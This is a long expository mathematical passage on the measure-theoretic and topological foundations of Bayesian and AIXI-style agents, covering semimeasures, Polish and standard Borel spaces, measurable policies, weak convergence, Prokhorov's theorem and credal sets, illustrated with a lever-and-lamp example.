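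A Bayesian agent's weights on environments can converge without converging on the true one. Suppose that in a "sturdy" environment R lights the lamp with probability 0.9, while in a "fragile" one the first pull of R puts the lamp out forever. In both, L lights the lamp with probability 0.5 unless R has broken it. With an even prior, any plan that begins with R has expected utility at most 0.45, while "always L" has 0.5. Pulling L never distinguishes the two environments, so the agent faces the same comparison at every step and never tries R, even if the environment is sturdy. Leike's "dogmatic prior" is a general construction of this kind, which keeps a Bayesian agent on a given bad policy for as long as that policy yields some reward. Meulemans and colleagues likewise note that for some choices of universal prior, AIXI does not converge to optimal behavior.

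### Semimeasures

AIXI's mixture contains environments whose probabilities sum to less than 1. Suppose that R lights the lamp with probability 0.8 and leaves it dark with probability 0.1, and that the remaining 0.1 is unassigned. With the coin-flipping policy, the four histories of length one then have total probability 0.95. A *semimeasure* assigns probabilities to finite histories so that each history is at least as probable as its one-step continuations combined. The *semimeasure loss* at a history is its probability minus the total probability of those continuations.

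The shortfalls arise because AIXI's hypotheses are programs. A program that receives random bits and prints observations assigns to each finite sequence the probability that its output begins with that sequence. A program that may stop printing therefore defines a semimeasure with a loss. Wyeth and Hutter explain that one cannot discard such programs because no algorithm can determine which programs define full probability measures, and approximating the mixture requires listing its members.

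Semimeasures fit into ordinary measure theory if the space also includes finite histories. Hay proves that every semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure on the set of finite and infinite sequences. The loss at w becomes the probability that the sequence is exactly w. Adding an observation, "end", that repeats forever once it occurs turns the semimeasure into an ordinary measure on a larger compact space. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using finite sequences to extend semimeasures to all events, and Wyeth and Hutter carry this out. They assign an event the probability of its infinite histories, plus the loss at every finite history whose continuations all lie in the event. This extension is not additive. In the example, the probabilities of "lit at step 0" and "dark at step 0" sum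 to 0.95, while the whole space has probability 1.

The loss can be interpreted as the probability that the history ends, perhaps because the agent dies. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter identify the loss with the probability of entering a state that gives zero reward forever. In the example, "always R" survives n steps with probability 0.9^n, so its expected utility is 0.08/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 for "always L".

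On this reading, the zero point of the reward scale matters. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each dark step and gets 0 for each lit one, with the same discounting. For infinite histories, this only subtracts 1 from the utility, which changes no preference. But a history that ends has no further dark steps, so "always R" now has value −0.05 and "always L" has −0.5, and the agent prefers R, the lever that may kill it. Martin and colleagues find such suicidal behavior in agents whose rewards are all negative. Leike's remark that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged therefore holds only if the environment is a full probability measure.

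Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to interpret the loss as ignorance: the program has stopped predicting, and the history continues in some unknown way. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, the set of all probability measures that give each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it. The missing probability at w can be distributed in any way over the infinite continuations of w. If the agent evaluates this set by its worst member, it calculates as if the lamp stays dark after a loss. "Always R" is again worth 0.42 with the original rewards and −0.58 with the shifted ones, so the agent prefers L in both cases.

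The worst case can still be better than death. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives reward 1, while action 2 gives reward 2 but has a 1/2 chance of termination before the reward arrives. The rewards have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1. Always taking action 2 has value 2/3 if termination means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance, because even the worst continuation gives reward 1 at every step. Action 1 is therefore better under the death reading, and action 2 under the ignorance reading.

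A third option, Solomonoff normalization, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. At the lever box, R would then light the lamp with probability 0.8/0.9, about 0.89, and the agent would prefer R on either reward scale.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. The way the loss arises gives little reason to expect this, since a program can stop printing while the agent is safe, or keep printing observations after the agent is destroyed. The ignorance reading also has a computational advantage. If programs can approximate both the semimeasure and a continuous, nonnegative utility from below, then a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. On the death reading, approximation from below can fail when rewards are negative. But as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, ignorance about how a history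 continues is not alone a reason to assume the worst, so the maximin rule needs a separate justification.

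## Continuous observations: Polish and standard Borel spaces

Many sensors report quantities such as temperature or brightness, which mathematicians usually model as real numbers. Suppose a meter reports the lamp's brightness, so that O = ℝ, while the agent still has two levers. The space of histories is not compact, for the same reason as with the counter that can show any natural number. The metric based on the first difference also stops being useful, because it puts any two histories with different first readings at distance 1, even if the readings are 0.5 and 0.50001.

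### Polish spaces

A space is *separable* if it has a countable *dense* subset, one with points arbitrarily near every point of the space. A sequence is *Cauchy* if its terms eventually all lie arbitrarily near one another, and a metric is *complete* if every Cauchy sequence converges to a point of the space. A *Polish* space is a separable space whose topology comes from some complete metric.

The real line is Polish, with the rational numbers as a dense subset. The open interval (0, 1) is Polish too, although under the usual distance the Cauchy sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … has no limit in it. The function ln(x/(1−x)) maps the interval onto the whole real line, and the distance between the images of two points defines a complete metric on the interval with the same open sets.

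No such metric exists for the rational numbers. By the Baire category theorem, if countably many closed sets cover a complete metric space, at least one of them contains a ball. Countably many one-point sets cover the rationals, and each is closed, but none contains a ball. An uncountable set in which any two points are at distance 1 is complete but not separable, so it is not Polish either.

If O is Polish, then so is (A×O)^ω. Take a complete metric on O and replace every distance above 1 by 1, which changes neither the convergent sequences nor the Cauchy ones. For two action-observation pairs x and x′, let δ(x, x′) be 1 if the actions differ, and otherwise the distance between the observations. Then define

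D(h, h′) = δ(x₀, x₀′) + γ·δ(x₁, x₁′) + γ²·δ(x₂, x₂′) + …

The steps from n onward contribute at most γ^n/(1−γ) to D, so histories converge in D exactly when they converge at every step. A Cauchy sequence of histories is Cauchy at every step, so it converges. One countable dense set consists of the histories whose readings come from a countable dense subset of O and which repeat one fixed pair from some step onward. For the original lamp, with "lit" and "dark" at distance 1, D gives the same topology as the old metric.

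An open set now corresponds to what an observer can confirm from finitely many readings of finite precision. For example, an observer with a precise enough instrument can confirm that the first reading is above 0.5, but can't confirm that it is exactly 0.5 at any finite precision. Clopen sets become rare because the only clopen subsets of the real line are the empty set and the line itself, so a clopen set of histories can restrict only the agent's first n actions, for some n. The indicator function of "the first reading is above 0.5" is therefore discontinuous.

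### Standard Borel spaces

The *Borel sets* of a space are the members of the smallest σ-algebra that contains its open sets. A *standard Borel space* is a set with a σ-algebra that consists of the Borel sets of some Polish topology on it. The rational numbers are an example, even though their usual topology is not Polish. Every set of rationals is Borel, so the rationals are isomorphic as a measurable space to the natural numbers, which are Polish.

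Any two standard Borel spaces with equally many points are isomorphic as measurable spaces (Kuratowski's isomorphism theorem), meaning that some one-to-one correspondence between them maps Borel sets to Borel sets in both directions. All uncountable standard Borel spaces have as many points as the real line. The real line, the space of all camera images with real-valued pixels, the histories of the on/off lamp and the histories of the brightness meter are therefore isomorphic as measurable spaces.

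Binary expansion shows how such different spaces can have matching Borel sets. It matches the numbers between 0 and 1 with infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Some numbers have two expansions, as 0.5 has 0.1000… and 0.0111…, but there are only countably many of these, and they can be paired one-to-one with their expansions in any order. The resulting correspondence preserves Borel sets but not nearness, since numbers just below and just above 0.5 have expansions that differ at the first digit.

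Uncountable standard Borel spaces thus differ only in topology, so a claim that involves only measurable sets and functions holds for all of them or for none. The Ionescu-Tulcea construction of μ^π needs only measurability, as do expected utilities, mixtures of environments and the convergence of posterior weights. The statement of Kolmogorov's extension theorem for real-valued readings does not involve a topology, so one can prove it by replacing the real line with a Borel-isomorphic compact space and using compactness there.

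Limits, continuity and compactness do depend on the topology. Giving the meter's histories the compact topology of the on/off lamp's histories would not produce a best history. Suppose the agent's utility is x²/(1+x²), where x is the first reading. This function has no maximum, whatever the topology. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum, so the utility must be discontinuous in the new topology. Assuming that utility is continuous therefore restricts the agent's preferences only once the topology is fixed, and the topology should reflect which readings the agent treats as nearly equivalent.

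### Histories of probability zero

Suppose that pulling R gives a brightness uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each reading then has probability zero, so the product formula gives 0 for the cylinder set of every finite history in which the agent pulls R. The formula therefore no longer determines a measure. An environment has to specify the probability of each interval of readings instead.

Bayesian updating has the same problem, because the formula for the posterior weights becomes 0/0. When the hypotheses have probability densities, one can use these in place of probabilities. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses give the brightness x the densities 2x and 2(1−x). At a reading of 0.8 the densities are 1.6 and 0.4, so the first hypothesis gets posterior weight 0.8. Regular conditional probabilities extend updating to beliefs without densities.

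### When the best policy is not measurable

A policy must be a measurable function of past readings, since otherwise the probability that the agent pulls R may be undefined. With finitely many actions and measurable, bounded, discounted rewards, this requirement does not lower the value the agent can achieve. The best achievable value after a history is the largest of finitely many measurable functions, so it is measurable too, and breaking ties in a fixed order keeps the agent's policy measurable.

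Continuous actions are harder, and *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light 2023) illustrates why with an example that David Blackwell gave in 1965. Suppose a dial shows a number s between 0 and 1, the agent sets a lever to any position a between 0 and 1, and a lamp lights exactly when the pair (s, a) lies in a certain Borel set B. The problem is trivial for any given s, since the agent just needs a position that lights the lamp, if there is one. The best achievable value is 1 on the *projection* of B, the set of all s for which some a lights the lamp, and 0 elsewhere. But the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel. It is a union of slices of B, one for each a, and a σ-algebra is only guaranteed to contain countable unions. If the dial reading is random, an agent planning one step earlier has to average this value over s, and a theory limited to Borel functions does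 not define the average.

A Borel policy may not exist when rules restrict which actions the agent may take in each state. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, cites a 1968 result of Blackwell's that the permitted state-action pairs can form a Borel set, with at least one permitted action in every state, while no Borel policy obeys the rules in every state. Allowing the policy to randomize does not change this.

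If some Borel policy does obey the rules, a weaker guarantee holds. For any probability distribution p over states and any ε > 0, some Borel policy comes within ε of the best value in all states except a set of p-probability zero. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit this approach to Blackwell and Ralph Strauch. Its drawback is that both the policy and the exceptional states depend on p.

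Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve removed the exceptions by allowing more policies. A set is *universally measurable* if, for every probability measure p, it differs from some Borel set only by a set of p-probability zero. Every probability measure on the Borel sets extends uniquely to these sets, so an agent's beliefs already assign them probabilities. Projections of Borel sets, called *analytic* sets, are universally measurable. Their *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* states that some universally measurable policy is within ε of the best value in every state. If a best action always exists, some universally measurable policy is exactly optimal. In Blackwell's example, such a policy lights the lamp at every dial reading where this is possible.

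The proof works backward from the last step, alternating between choosing the best action and averaging over the next state. It uses *upper semianalytic* functions, for which the set of points with value above c is analytic for every c. (Bertsekas and Shreve minimize costs, so they use the mirror image.) Choosing the best action projects these sets, and the projection of an analytic set is analytic. Averaging with a Borel kernel also keeps the function upper semianalytic. The larger class of universally measurable functions would not work, because the corresponding step can produce a function outside that class, as *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) points out. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) still uses the method, working with bounded upper semianalytic functions.

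For an agent with a single belief, the repair changes little. Bertsekas and Shreve note that from any fixed starting state, Borel policies and universally measurable ones achieve the same best value. The exceptional states have probability zero, so the agent can ignore them. The same holds for a countable class of environments with positive prior weights, since any event with probability zero under the mixture has probability zero in every environment in the class.

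Under the maximin rule, however, if the agent's hypothesis permits, for each s, an environment in which the dial shows s, then no dial reading is negligible, because the adversary can choose one at which the Borel policy does badly. Yu therefore concludes that Borel policies are in general inadequate for minimax problems.

Universally measurable policies don't fully solve the minimax problem either. Finding the best worst case means projecting complements of analytic sets, and these complements need not be analytic. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that all such projections are universally measurable. Yu therefore adds an axiom, analytic determinacy, under which one player has a winning strategy in each of a certain class of infinite games. Yu also assumes that the agent never sees the opponent's actions and that the opponent cannot change which observable events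 have probability zero. Under these assumptions, nearly optimal universally measurable policies exist. The assumption about probability-zero events excludes the adversary who chooses the dial reading.

If A and O are finite, there are only countably many finite histories, so every policy is measurable, and its quality does not depend on an axiom about infinite games. For continuous observations and actions, continuity and compactness usually avoid this dependence.

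### Bounded observations

If O is compact, then (A×O)^ω is compact for any finite A. The diagonal argument still works, except that each step keeps a subsequence whose readings converge rather than are equal. A camera image with n pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, is a point of the compact space [0,1]^n, so the histories of an agent with such a camera form a compact space.

Boundedness is a mild assumption about an agent, since real sensors have a maximum reading. Rescaling an unbounded quantity does not by itself make its range compact. The function x/(1+|x|) maps the real line onto the open interval (−1, 1), which becomes compact only if one adds the endpoints as readings of "minus infinity" and "infinity". A utility such as sin x, which keeps oscillating as x grows, has no continuous extension to these endpoints.

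A digital camera has finitely many possible images, so the theory for finite O applies to it. But that theory's metric puts two images that differ by one shade in one pixel as far apart as a black image and a white one. Treating pixel values as points of [0,1] keeps the space compact and places similar images close together.

### Randomized actions as points of ΔA

Let ΔA be the set of probability distributions on A. For two levers, a distribution is determined by the probability p of pulling R, so ΔA is the interval [0,1]. For any finite A, ΔA is compact, and one can treat its points as the agent's actions. The agent chooses a distribution, and the environment draws a lever from it and returns both the lever and the usual observation. The new action set is ΔA and the new observation set is A×O. At the original lever box, an agent that chooses p = 0.3 observes "R, lit" with probability 0.3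 × 0.9 = 0.27.

A deterministic policy in the new problem replaces a randomized policy in the old one, and the histories still form a compact space if O is compact. The encoding also reveals the assumption that the agent has a source of randomness the environment cannot influence. Suppose an adversary disables one lever before each pull, while the other always lights the lamp. If the adversary knows p but not which lever the agent will draw, p = 0.5 guarantees a 0.5 chance of light. If the adversary also controls the draw, no choice of p guarantees a positive chance of light. In the encoded problem, both cases are hypotheses about the environment.

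Randomization also gives limits to sequences of deterministic policies that would otherwise have none. Suppose the first reading is uniformly distributed on [0,1], and policy n then pulls R if the n-th binary digit of the reading is 1, and L otherwise. No subsequence of these policies converges, because along any subsequence the digits keep changing for almost every reading. But within any interval, the fraction of readings for which policy n pulls R tends to one half. The expected reward for that pull therefore converges to that of an agent that ignores the reading and pulls R with probability 0.5.

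### Continuity and measurable choice

Light explains that an optimal Borel policy exists if the set of actions is compact, the rewards are bounded and continuous, and the transition probabilities vary continuously with state and action. The rewards can also be upper semicontinuous instead of continuous, which allows them to jump up at a limit but not down.

Recent work on robust decision processes, where the agent faces a set of possible environments, uses a similar argument. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), the agent chooses a point of ΔA, and the agent's worst-case value is continuous in the state and that point. Since ΔA is compact, a best point exists in every state, and a measurable selection theorem shows that the agent can choose these points by a Borel rule. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) assumes that some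 measurable rule picks a permitted action in every state. This assumption excludes Blackwell's 1968 example.

A Borel policy can still be hard to implement. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025) observes that the best policy may be discontinuous, while neural networks with continuous activation functions represent only continuous functions. For example, suppose the dial reading s and the lever position a both range from −1 to 1, and the reward is |a| + s·a. The best position is 1 when s is positive and −1 when s is negative. Any continuous deterministic policy loses at least 1 at some reading. If it chooses a ≤ 0 at s = 1 or a ≥ 0 at s = −1, it earns 0 there instead of 2. Otherwise, it passes through a = 0 at some reading, where it earns 0 instead of at least 1. A randomized policy can avoid this loss by choosing 1 with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at s = −0.1 to 1 at s =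 0.1, and choosing −1 otherwise. This policy is a continuous function from readings to distributions over positions, and its expected loss is at most 0.025.

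## Weak convergence, duality and compact sets of beliefs

Once an agent has fixed its policy, its belief is a probability distribution on the space of histories. Let X be a metric space, such as the space of histories, and let ΔX be the set of probability distributions on its Borel sets. For a distribution μ and a bounded measurable function f, write μ(f) for the expectation of f under μ. A sequence μ₁, μ₂, … *converges weakly* to μ if μₙ(f) converges to μ(f) for every bounded continuous function f.

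### Agreement on finite histories

If A and O are finite, beliefs μₙ converge weakly to a belief μ exactly when the probability of every finite history under μₙ converges to its probability under μ. Weak convergence implies this because the indicator function of a cylinder set is continuous. Conversely, for any continuous f and ε > 0, there is a function g of the first k steps, for some k, that stays within ε of f. Since g is a weighted sum of the indicators of finitely many cylinder sets, μₙ(g) converges to μ(g), and so μₙ(f) eventually stays within 3ε of μ(f).

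Suppose the agent at the lever box always pulls L, and let μₙ be the belief that the lamp lights with probability 0.5 for n steps and then breaks permanently. These beliefs converge weakly to the belief μ that the lamp never breaks, since μₙ and μ agree on every history of length n or less. The expected utility under μₙ is 0.5 · (1 − 0.9^n), which tends to 0.5, the expected utility under μ. But the event that the lamp lights infinitely often has probability 0 under every μₙ and 1 under μ. Weak convergence therefore suits an agent with a continuous utility function, but it does not capture differences that matter to an agent that cares about the infinitely distant future.

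For a given environment, the belief μ^π also varies continuously with the policy π. The probability of a finite history is a product of finitely many factors, so it converges whenever the policies' action probabilities converge after every history. Because the space of policies is compact, every continuous utility function has a best policy in that environment.

If the observations are natural numbers, it is still enough to check the probabilities of finite histories, provided that their limits come from a probability distribution. This follows from a result in *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures*, where Sagitov (2020) proves that in a separable metric space it is enough to check a class of sets that is closed under intersection and contains arbitrarily small neighborhoods of every point. With real-valued readings, this test is useless because most finite histories have probability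 zero. Beliefs then converge weakly exactly when the joint distribution of the first k actions and readings converges weakly for every k.

### Events whose probability jumps in the limit

A point mass at x in the interval [0,1] is the belief that a reading will be exactly x. For every continuous function f on [0,1], the expectations under the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … are f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999), …, which converge to f(1), so the point masses converge weakly to the point mass at 1. But the event "the reading is exactly 1" has probability 0 under each point mass in the sequence and probability 1 under the limit.

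*Topological description of the Borel probability space* (2021) gives the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3, … as a sequence with no subsequence that converges on every event. Along any subsequence, the probability of the event containing every second point of that subsequence alternates between 0 and 1. The point masses also don't converge in total variation distance, which is 1 between any two of them. Weak convergence suits an agent with an imprecise sensor better, because no sensor of finite precision can tell all of these values from 0.

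Probabilities can jump in only one direction for open sets, and in the other for closed sets. By a result known as the Portmanteau theorem, μₙ converges weakly to μ exactly when every open set U satisfies

μ(U) ≤ lim inf μₙ(U),

or equivalently when every closed set F satisfies μ(F) ≥ lim sup μₙ(F). For example, let μₙ be the belief that the lamp lights at step n and at no other time. The limit is the belief that it never lights. "The lamp lights at some time" is open, and its probability drops from 1 to 0. So if an observer could confirm a hypothesis in finite time, its probability can fall in the limit but can't rise.

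An event's probabilities converge to its probability under the limit if the limit gives probability zero to the event's *boundary*, the set of points arbitrarily close to both members and nonmembers of the event. For "the first reading is above 0.5", the condition is that the limit gives probability zero to a first reading of exactly 0.5.

### Expectations as linear functionals

Let X now be a compact metric space, and let C(X) be the space of continuous real-valued functions on X. The norm ‖f‖ is the largest value of |f(x)| over x in X. A *linear functional* T assigns a real number T(f) to each f in C(X), with T(af + bg) = aT(f) + bT(g) for all real numbers a and b. It is continuous if there is a constant K such that |T(f)| ≤ K‖f‖ for every f in C(X).

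By the Riesz–Markov theorem, the continuous linear functionals on C(X) are exactly the integrals T(f) = ∫ f dm against finite signed measures m, and T determines m. For example, the difference in expected utility between two beliefs μ and ν, ν(f) − μ(f), is a continuous linear functional of the utility function f, with signed measure ν − μ.

Probability distributions correspond to the functionals that are *monotone*, meaning that T(f) ≤ T(g) whenever f ≤ g, and *normalized*, meaning that T(1) = 1. Such a functional is automatically continuous, because f lies between −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, so by monotonicity T(f) does too. *Statistical mechanics of mean-field disordered systems* (2023) therefore states the theorem for positive functionals without assuming continuity.

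This case of the theorem has a short proof when A and O are finite. Let p(w) be the value of T at the indicator function of C(w). That indicator is the sum of the indicators for the one-step continuations of w, so the numbers p(w) are consistent, and Carathéodory's theorem extends them to a distribution μ. T and μ agree on functions that depend on only finitely many steps, and hence on all continuous functions.

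In most compact spaces, few indicator functions are continuous. Van Neerven (2021), in *Functional Analysis*, therefore defines the measure of an open set U as the supremum of T(f), where T is the given functional and f ranges over continuous functions that take values between 0 and 1 and vanish outside some compact subset of U. If T is not monotone, he first writes it as the difference of two monotone functionals. The first of these maps each continuous f ≥ 0 to the supremum of T(g) over all continuous g with 0 ≤ g ≤ f.

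By the theorem, if an agent assigns a value to every continuous utility function, and these values are linear, monotone and normalized, then they are expectations under exactly one belief. Worst-case expectations over a set of distributions are also monotone and normalized, but they are generally not linear. Suppose R lights the lamp with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. A prize for light then has worst-case value 0.3, and a prize for darkness has worst-case value 0.1. The two prizes together are worth 1 rather than 0.4, because the agent is certain to win one of them.

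On a noncompact space, a monotone, normalized linear functional need not be an expectation. For example, the axiom of choice lets us extend the limit from convergent sequences to a monotone linear functional on all bounded sequences. Applied to functions of the number on a counter, this functional assigns 0 to the indicator of each single number but 1 to the constant function 1, which is impossible for an expectation under a countably additive measure.

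### "Weak" and "weak-*"

C(X) is a *Banach space*, a vector space with a norm in which every Cauchy sequence converges. The continuous linear functionals on a Banach space V form another Banach space, its *dual* V\*. In the *weak* topology on V, a sequence vₙ converges to v if T(vₙ) converges to T(v) for every T in V\*. In the *weak-\** topology on V\*, a sequence Tₙ converges to T if Tₙ(v) converges to T(v) for every v in V.

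For compact X, the finite signed measures are the dual of C(X), so what probabilists call weak convergence is weak-* convergence in functional analysis. Van Neerven notes the mismatch but keeps the probabilists' term because it is well established.

Functional analysts use "weak topology" for a different topology on the space of signed measures. Every bounded measurable function g defines a continuous linear functional m ↦ ∫ g dm on this space, so convergence in this topology requires the probability of every event to converge. The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … don't converge in it.

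### Why the space of beliefs is compact

If X is compact, so is ΔX. For histories with finite A and O, the diagonal argument is again enough to prove this. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so applying the argument along a list of the finite histories shows that any sequence of beliefs has a subsequence on which the probability of every finite history converges. Each consistency condition involves only finitely many histories, so the limits satisfy it too and therefore define a probability distribution.

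For a general compact metric space X, the compactness of ΔX follows from the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, which states that for any Banach space V, the linear functionals T with |T(v)| ≤ ‖v‖ for all v form a compact set in the weak-* topology. To prove the theorem, we can treat each functional as a list of its values, with an entry between −‖v‖ and ‖v‖ for every v. The space of all such lists is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Linearity is a collection of equations that each involve at most three entries, and limits preserve such equations, so the linear lists form a closed, and therefore compact, subset. Limits also preserve monotonicity and normalization. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, the linear functionals on C(X) with these two properties are the members of ΔX, so ΔX is compact.

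The Banach–Alaoglu theorem concerns open covers, and one needs separability to conclude that sequences have convergent subsequences. C(X) is separable when X is a compact metric space. If f₁, f₂, … are dense among the continuous functions of norm at most 1, then

ρ(μ, ν) = ½·|μ(f₁) − ν(f₁)| + ¼·|μ(f₂) − ν(f₂)| + …

is a metric for weak convergence on ΔX. Van Neerven shows what can go wrong otherwise, using the space of bounded sequences, which is not separable. Let Tₙ be the functional that reads off the n-th term. No subsequence of these functionals converges, because some bounded sequence alternates between 1 and −1 along it. The functionals Tₙ are the point masses on the natural numbers.

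*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states that compactness of X is also necessary for compactness of ΔX. If a sequence of points has no convergent subsequence, then neither does the sequence of point masses at those points.

### Mass that escapes to infinity

Suppose again that a counter replaces the lamp, and let νₖ be the belief that the counter first shows k and then 0 ever after. For any number j, the probability under νₖ that the counter first shows j is 0 whenever k > j. A weak limit of any subsequence would therefore assign probability 0 to every possible first number. These probabilities must sum to 1, so no subsequence of the νₖ converges weakly.

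If the counter instead first shows 0 with probability 0.5 and k otherwise, only half of the probability escapes as k grows. The limiting probabilities of finite histories then form a semimeasure with a loss of 0.5 at the empty history. This loss comes from probability moving to ever larger numbers, not from death or a program that stops printing.

A family of distributions is *tight* if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set has probability at least 1 − ε under every member. For the counter, a family is tight exactly when, for every step t and every ε > 0, there is a bound c such that the number at step t exceeds c with probability at most ε under every member. If cₜ is the bound at step t for the tolerance ε/2^(t+1), then the probability of exceeding any of the bounds is at most ε, and the set of histories that stay within them is compact because it leaves finitely many possibilities at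 each step. The bounds may grow with t, so the family of all beliefs under which the number at step t is at most t² is tight.

An agent with finitely many actions cannot make probability escape by its choice of policy. It has only finitely many possible action sequences up to step t, so in a given environment one bound on the number at step t works for all of them. The beliefs μ^π, over all policies π in that environment, therefore form a tight family. Escape requires infinitely many environments, as in the example of the νₖ.

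By Prokhorov's theorem, every sequence from a tight family of probability measures on a metric space has a weakly convergent subsequence. Conversely, if the space is Polish and every sequence from a family has a weakly convergent subsequence, then the family is tight.

Van Neerven proves the first half by reducing it to compact spaces:

1. Choose compact sets K₁ ⊆ K₂ ⊆ … such that every member of the family gives Kⱼ probability at least 1 − 2^(−j).
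2. Restrict the distributions μₙ in a given sequence to K₁. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, some subsequence of the restrictions converges weakly to a measure on K₁. Repeat this for K₂, K₃ and so on, and take a diagonal subsequence that works for every Kⱼ.
3. The limit on Kⱼ has mass between 1 − 2^(−j) and 1, and these limits increase with j. Together they define a measure μ with total mass exactly 1.
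4. Let f be a continuous function with values between −1 and 1. What lies outside Kⱼ contributes at most 2 · 2^(−j) to the difference between μₙ(f) and μ(f), and the rest of the difference vanishes along the subsequence. Since j is arbitrary, μₙ(f) converges to μ(f).

In the third step, tightness ensures that the total mass is 1. Infradistributions need a modified version of the theorem because their measures can have different total masses.

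Even when no probability escapes to infinity, the expectation of an unbounded function can fail to converge. In an exercise of Sagitov's, the nth distribution puts probability 1 − 1/n on 0 and 1/n on n². These distributions are tight and converge weakly to the point mass at 0, but the nth has mean n. If they were an agent's hypotheses about its reward, the expected reward would grow without bound along the sequence but be 0 under the limiting hypothesis.

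### Completeness and the rational numbers

The first half of Prokhorov's theorem does not require a complete space. *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem* (2020) extends it to all Hausdorff spaces, in which any two points have disjoint neighborhoods. The converse uses completeness. In Sagitov's proof, for each k, finitely many balls of radius 1/k hold nearly all the probability under every member of the family. The set of points that lie in all these finite unions of balls can be covered by finitely many balls of any given radius. The closure of such a set is compact if the space is complete, but may not be otherwise, because the space may lack some of the limit points.

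The converse can fail on the rational numbers. Any single distribution on them is tight, since finitely many points hold nearly all of its probability. Le Cam proved that the distributions in a weakly convergent sequence also form a tight set. But David Preiss proved that some compact set of distributions on the rationals is not tight. Pol and Zakrzewski (2019), in *On Mazurkiewicz's sets, thin σ-ideals of compact sets*, refine this result using a simpler example by R. O. Davies.

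Davies's example starts with all pairs (t, s) of infinite binary sequences. For each t, the pairs with first entry t form line t. There are as many compact sets that meet every line as there are binary sequences, so we can label these sets with the sequences t. From each line t, we remove one point that belongs to the compact set labeled t, and we call the remaining space E. We must choose the labels and points with some care to make E a Borel set. Let λₜ be the distribution on line t for which the digits of s are fair coin flips. Removing one point does not affect λₜ, and λₜ varies continuously with t, so these distributions form a compact set.

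But the family of measures λₜ is not tight. The construction of E removes a point from each compact set that meets every line, so no such set lies within E. Every compact subset of E therefore misses some line t, and λₜ gives that subset probability zero. Pol and Zakrzewski transfer the example to the rationals using a continuous map from E under which compact sets have compact preimages.

Preiss's set of distributions is compact, so for every bounded continuous utility function, some distribution in the set minimizes expected utility. His result is therefore not a problem for an agent, and only rules out using tightness as a test for compactness. The limits missing from the rationals are a more serious problem. For example, the point masses at 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, …, which approach the square root of 2, have no weakly convergent subsequence in the space of distributions on the rationals.

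### The space of credal sets

If an agent's hypotheses are credal sets, we also need a distance between sets. The *Hausdorff distance* between two nonempty compact sets is the smallest r such that every point of either set lies within r of some point of the other. For example, suppose a belief specifies only the probability that the next pull of R lights the lamp, and measure the distance between two beliefs by the difference in this probability. The credal sets [0.3, 0.9] and [0.5, 0.8] are then 0.2 apart, because 0.3 is 0.2 from the nearest point of the second interval and no point of either interval is farther from the other.

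Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, show that if X is a compact metric space, the credal sets on X also form a compact space under Hausdorff distance. They start from the standard fact that the nonempty closed subsets of a compact metric space form a compact space. For any ε > 0, finitely many distributions come within ε of every member of ΔX, and every closed set is within ε of some set of these distributions. They then need to show that limits of convex sets are convex. If two distributions lie in the limit set, the approximating sets contain distributions near them and, being convex, also contain the mixtures of those nearby distributions. These mixtures converge to the corresponding mixture of the original two, so the limit set contains that mixture as well.

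If X is only Polish, Caprio and colleagues prove only that the space of compact credal sets is complete. It need not be compact, since the one-member sets {νₖ} from the counterexample have no convergent subsequence. For such X, Caprio and colleagues measure the distance between distributions with the *Prokhorov metric*. The distance between μ and ν is the infimum of the ε > 0 for which μ(B) ≤ ν(B^ε) + ε and ν(B) ≤ μ(B^ε) + ε for every closed set B, where B^ε is the set of points less than ε away from B. On a separable metric space, convergence in this metric is the same as weak convergence.

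Pakshirajan and Sreehari (2021), in *An expository note on Prohorov metric and Prohorov Theorem*, compute the Prohorov distance between the uniform distribution on [0,1] and the distribution that puts probability 2/3 on 0 and 1/3 on 1/4. The distance is 3/8. The set {0, 1/4} has probability 1 under the second distribution, and enlarging it by 3/8 gives it probability 5/8 under the first. This is just enough, because the two probabilities may differ by at most 3/8.

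The worst-case expectations of continuous functions determine a credal set, much as expectations determine a single distribution. If μ lies outside a credal set, some continuous function has a lower expectation under μ than under any member of the set. Caprio and colleagues show that countably many functions are enough to determine the set, and characterize the number sequences that can occur as their best-case expectations. (The worst case for f is minus the best case for −f.) This gives a continuous one-to-one correspondence between credal sets and a compact convex set of number sequences.

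One consequence is that every continuous map from credal sets to credal sets has a fixed point, but repeated updating need not converge to one. If the lamp switches between lit and dark at every step, an interval that starts at [0.2, 0.3] for the probability of light alternates forever between [0.7, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.3]. The fixed points are the intervals centered on 0.5, such as [0.4, 0.6].

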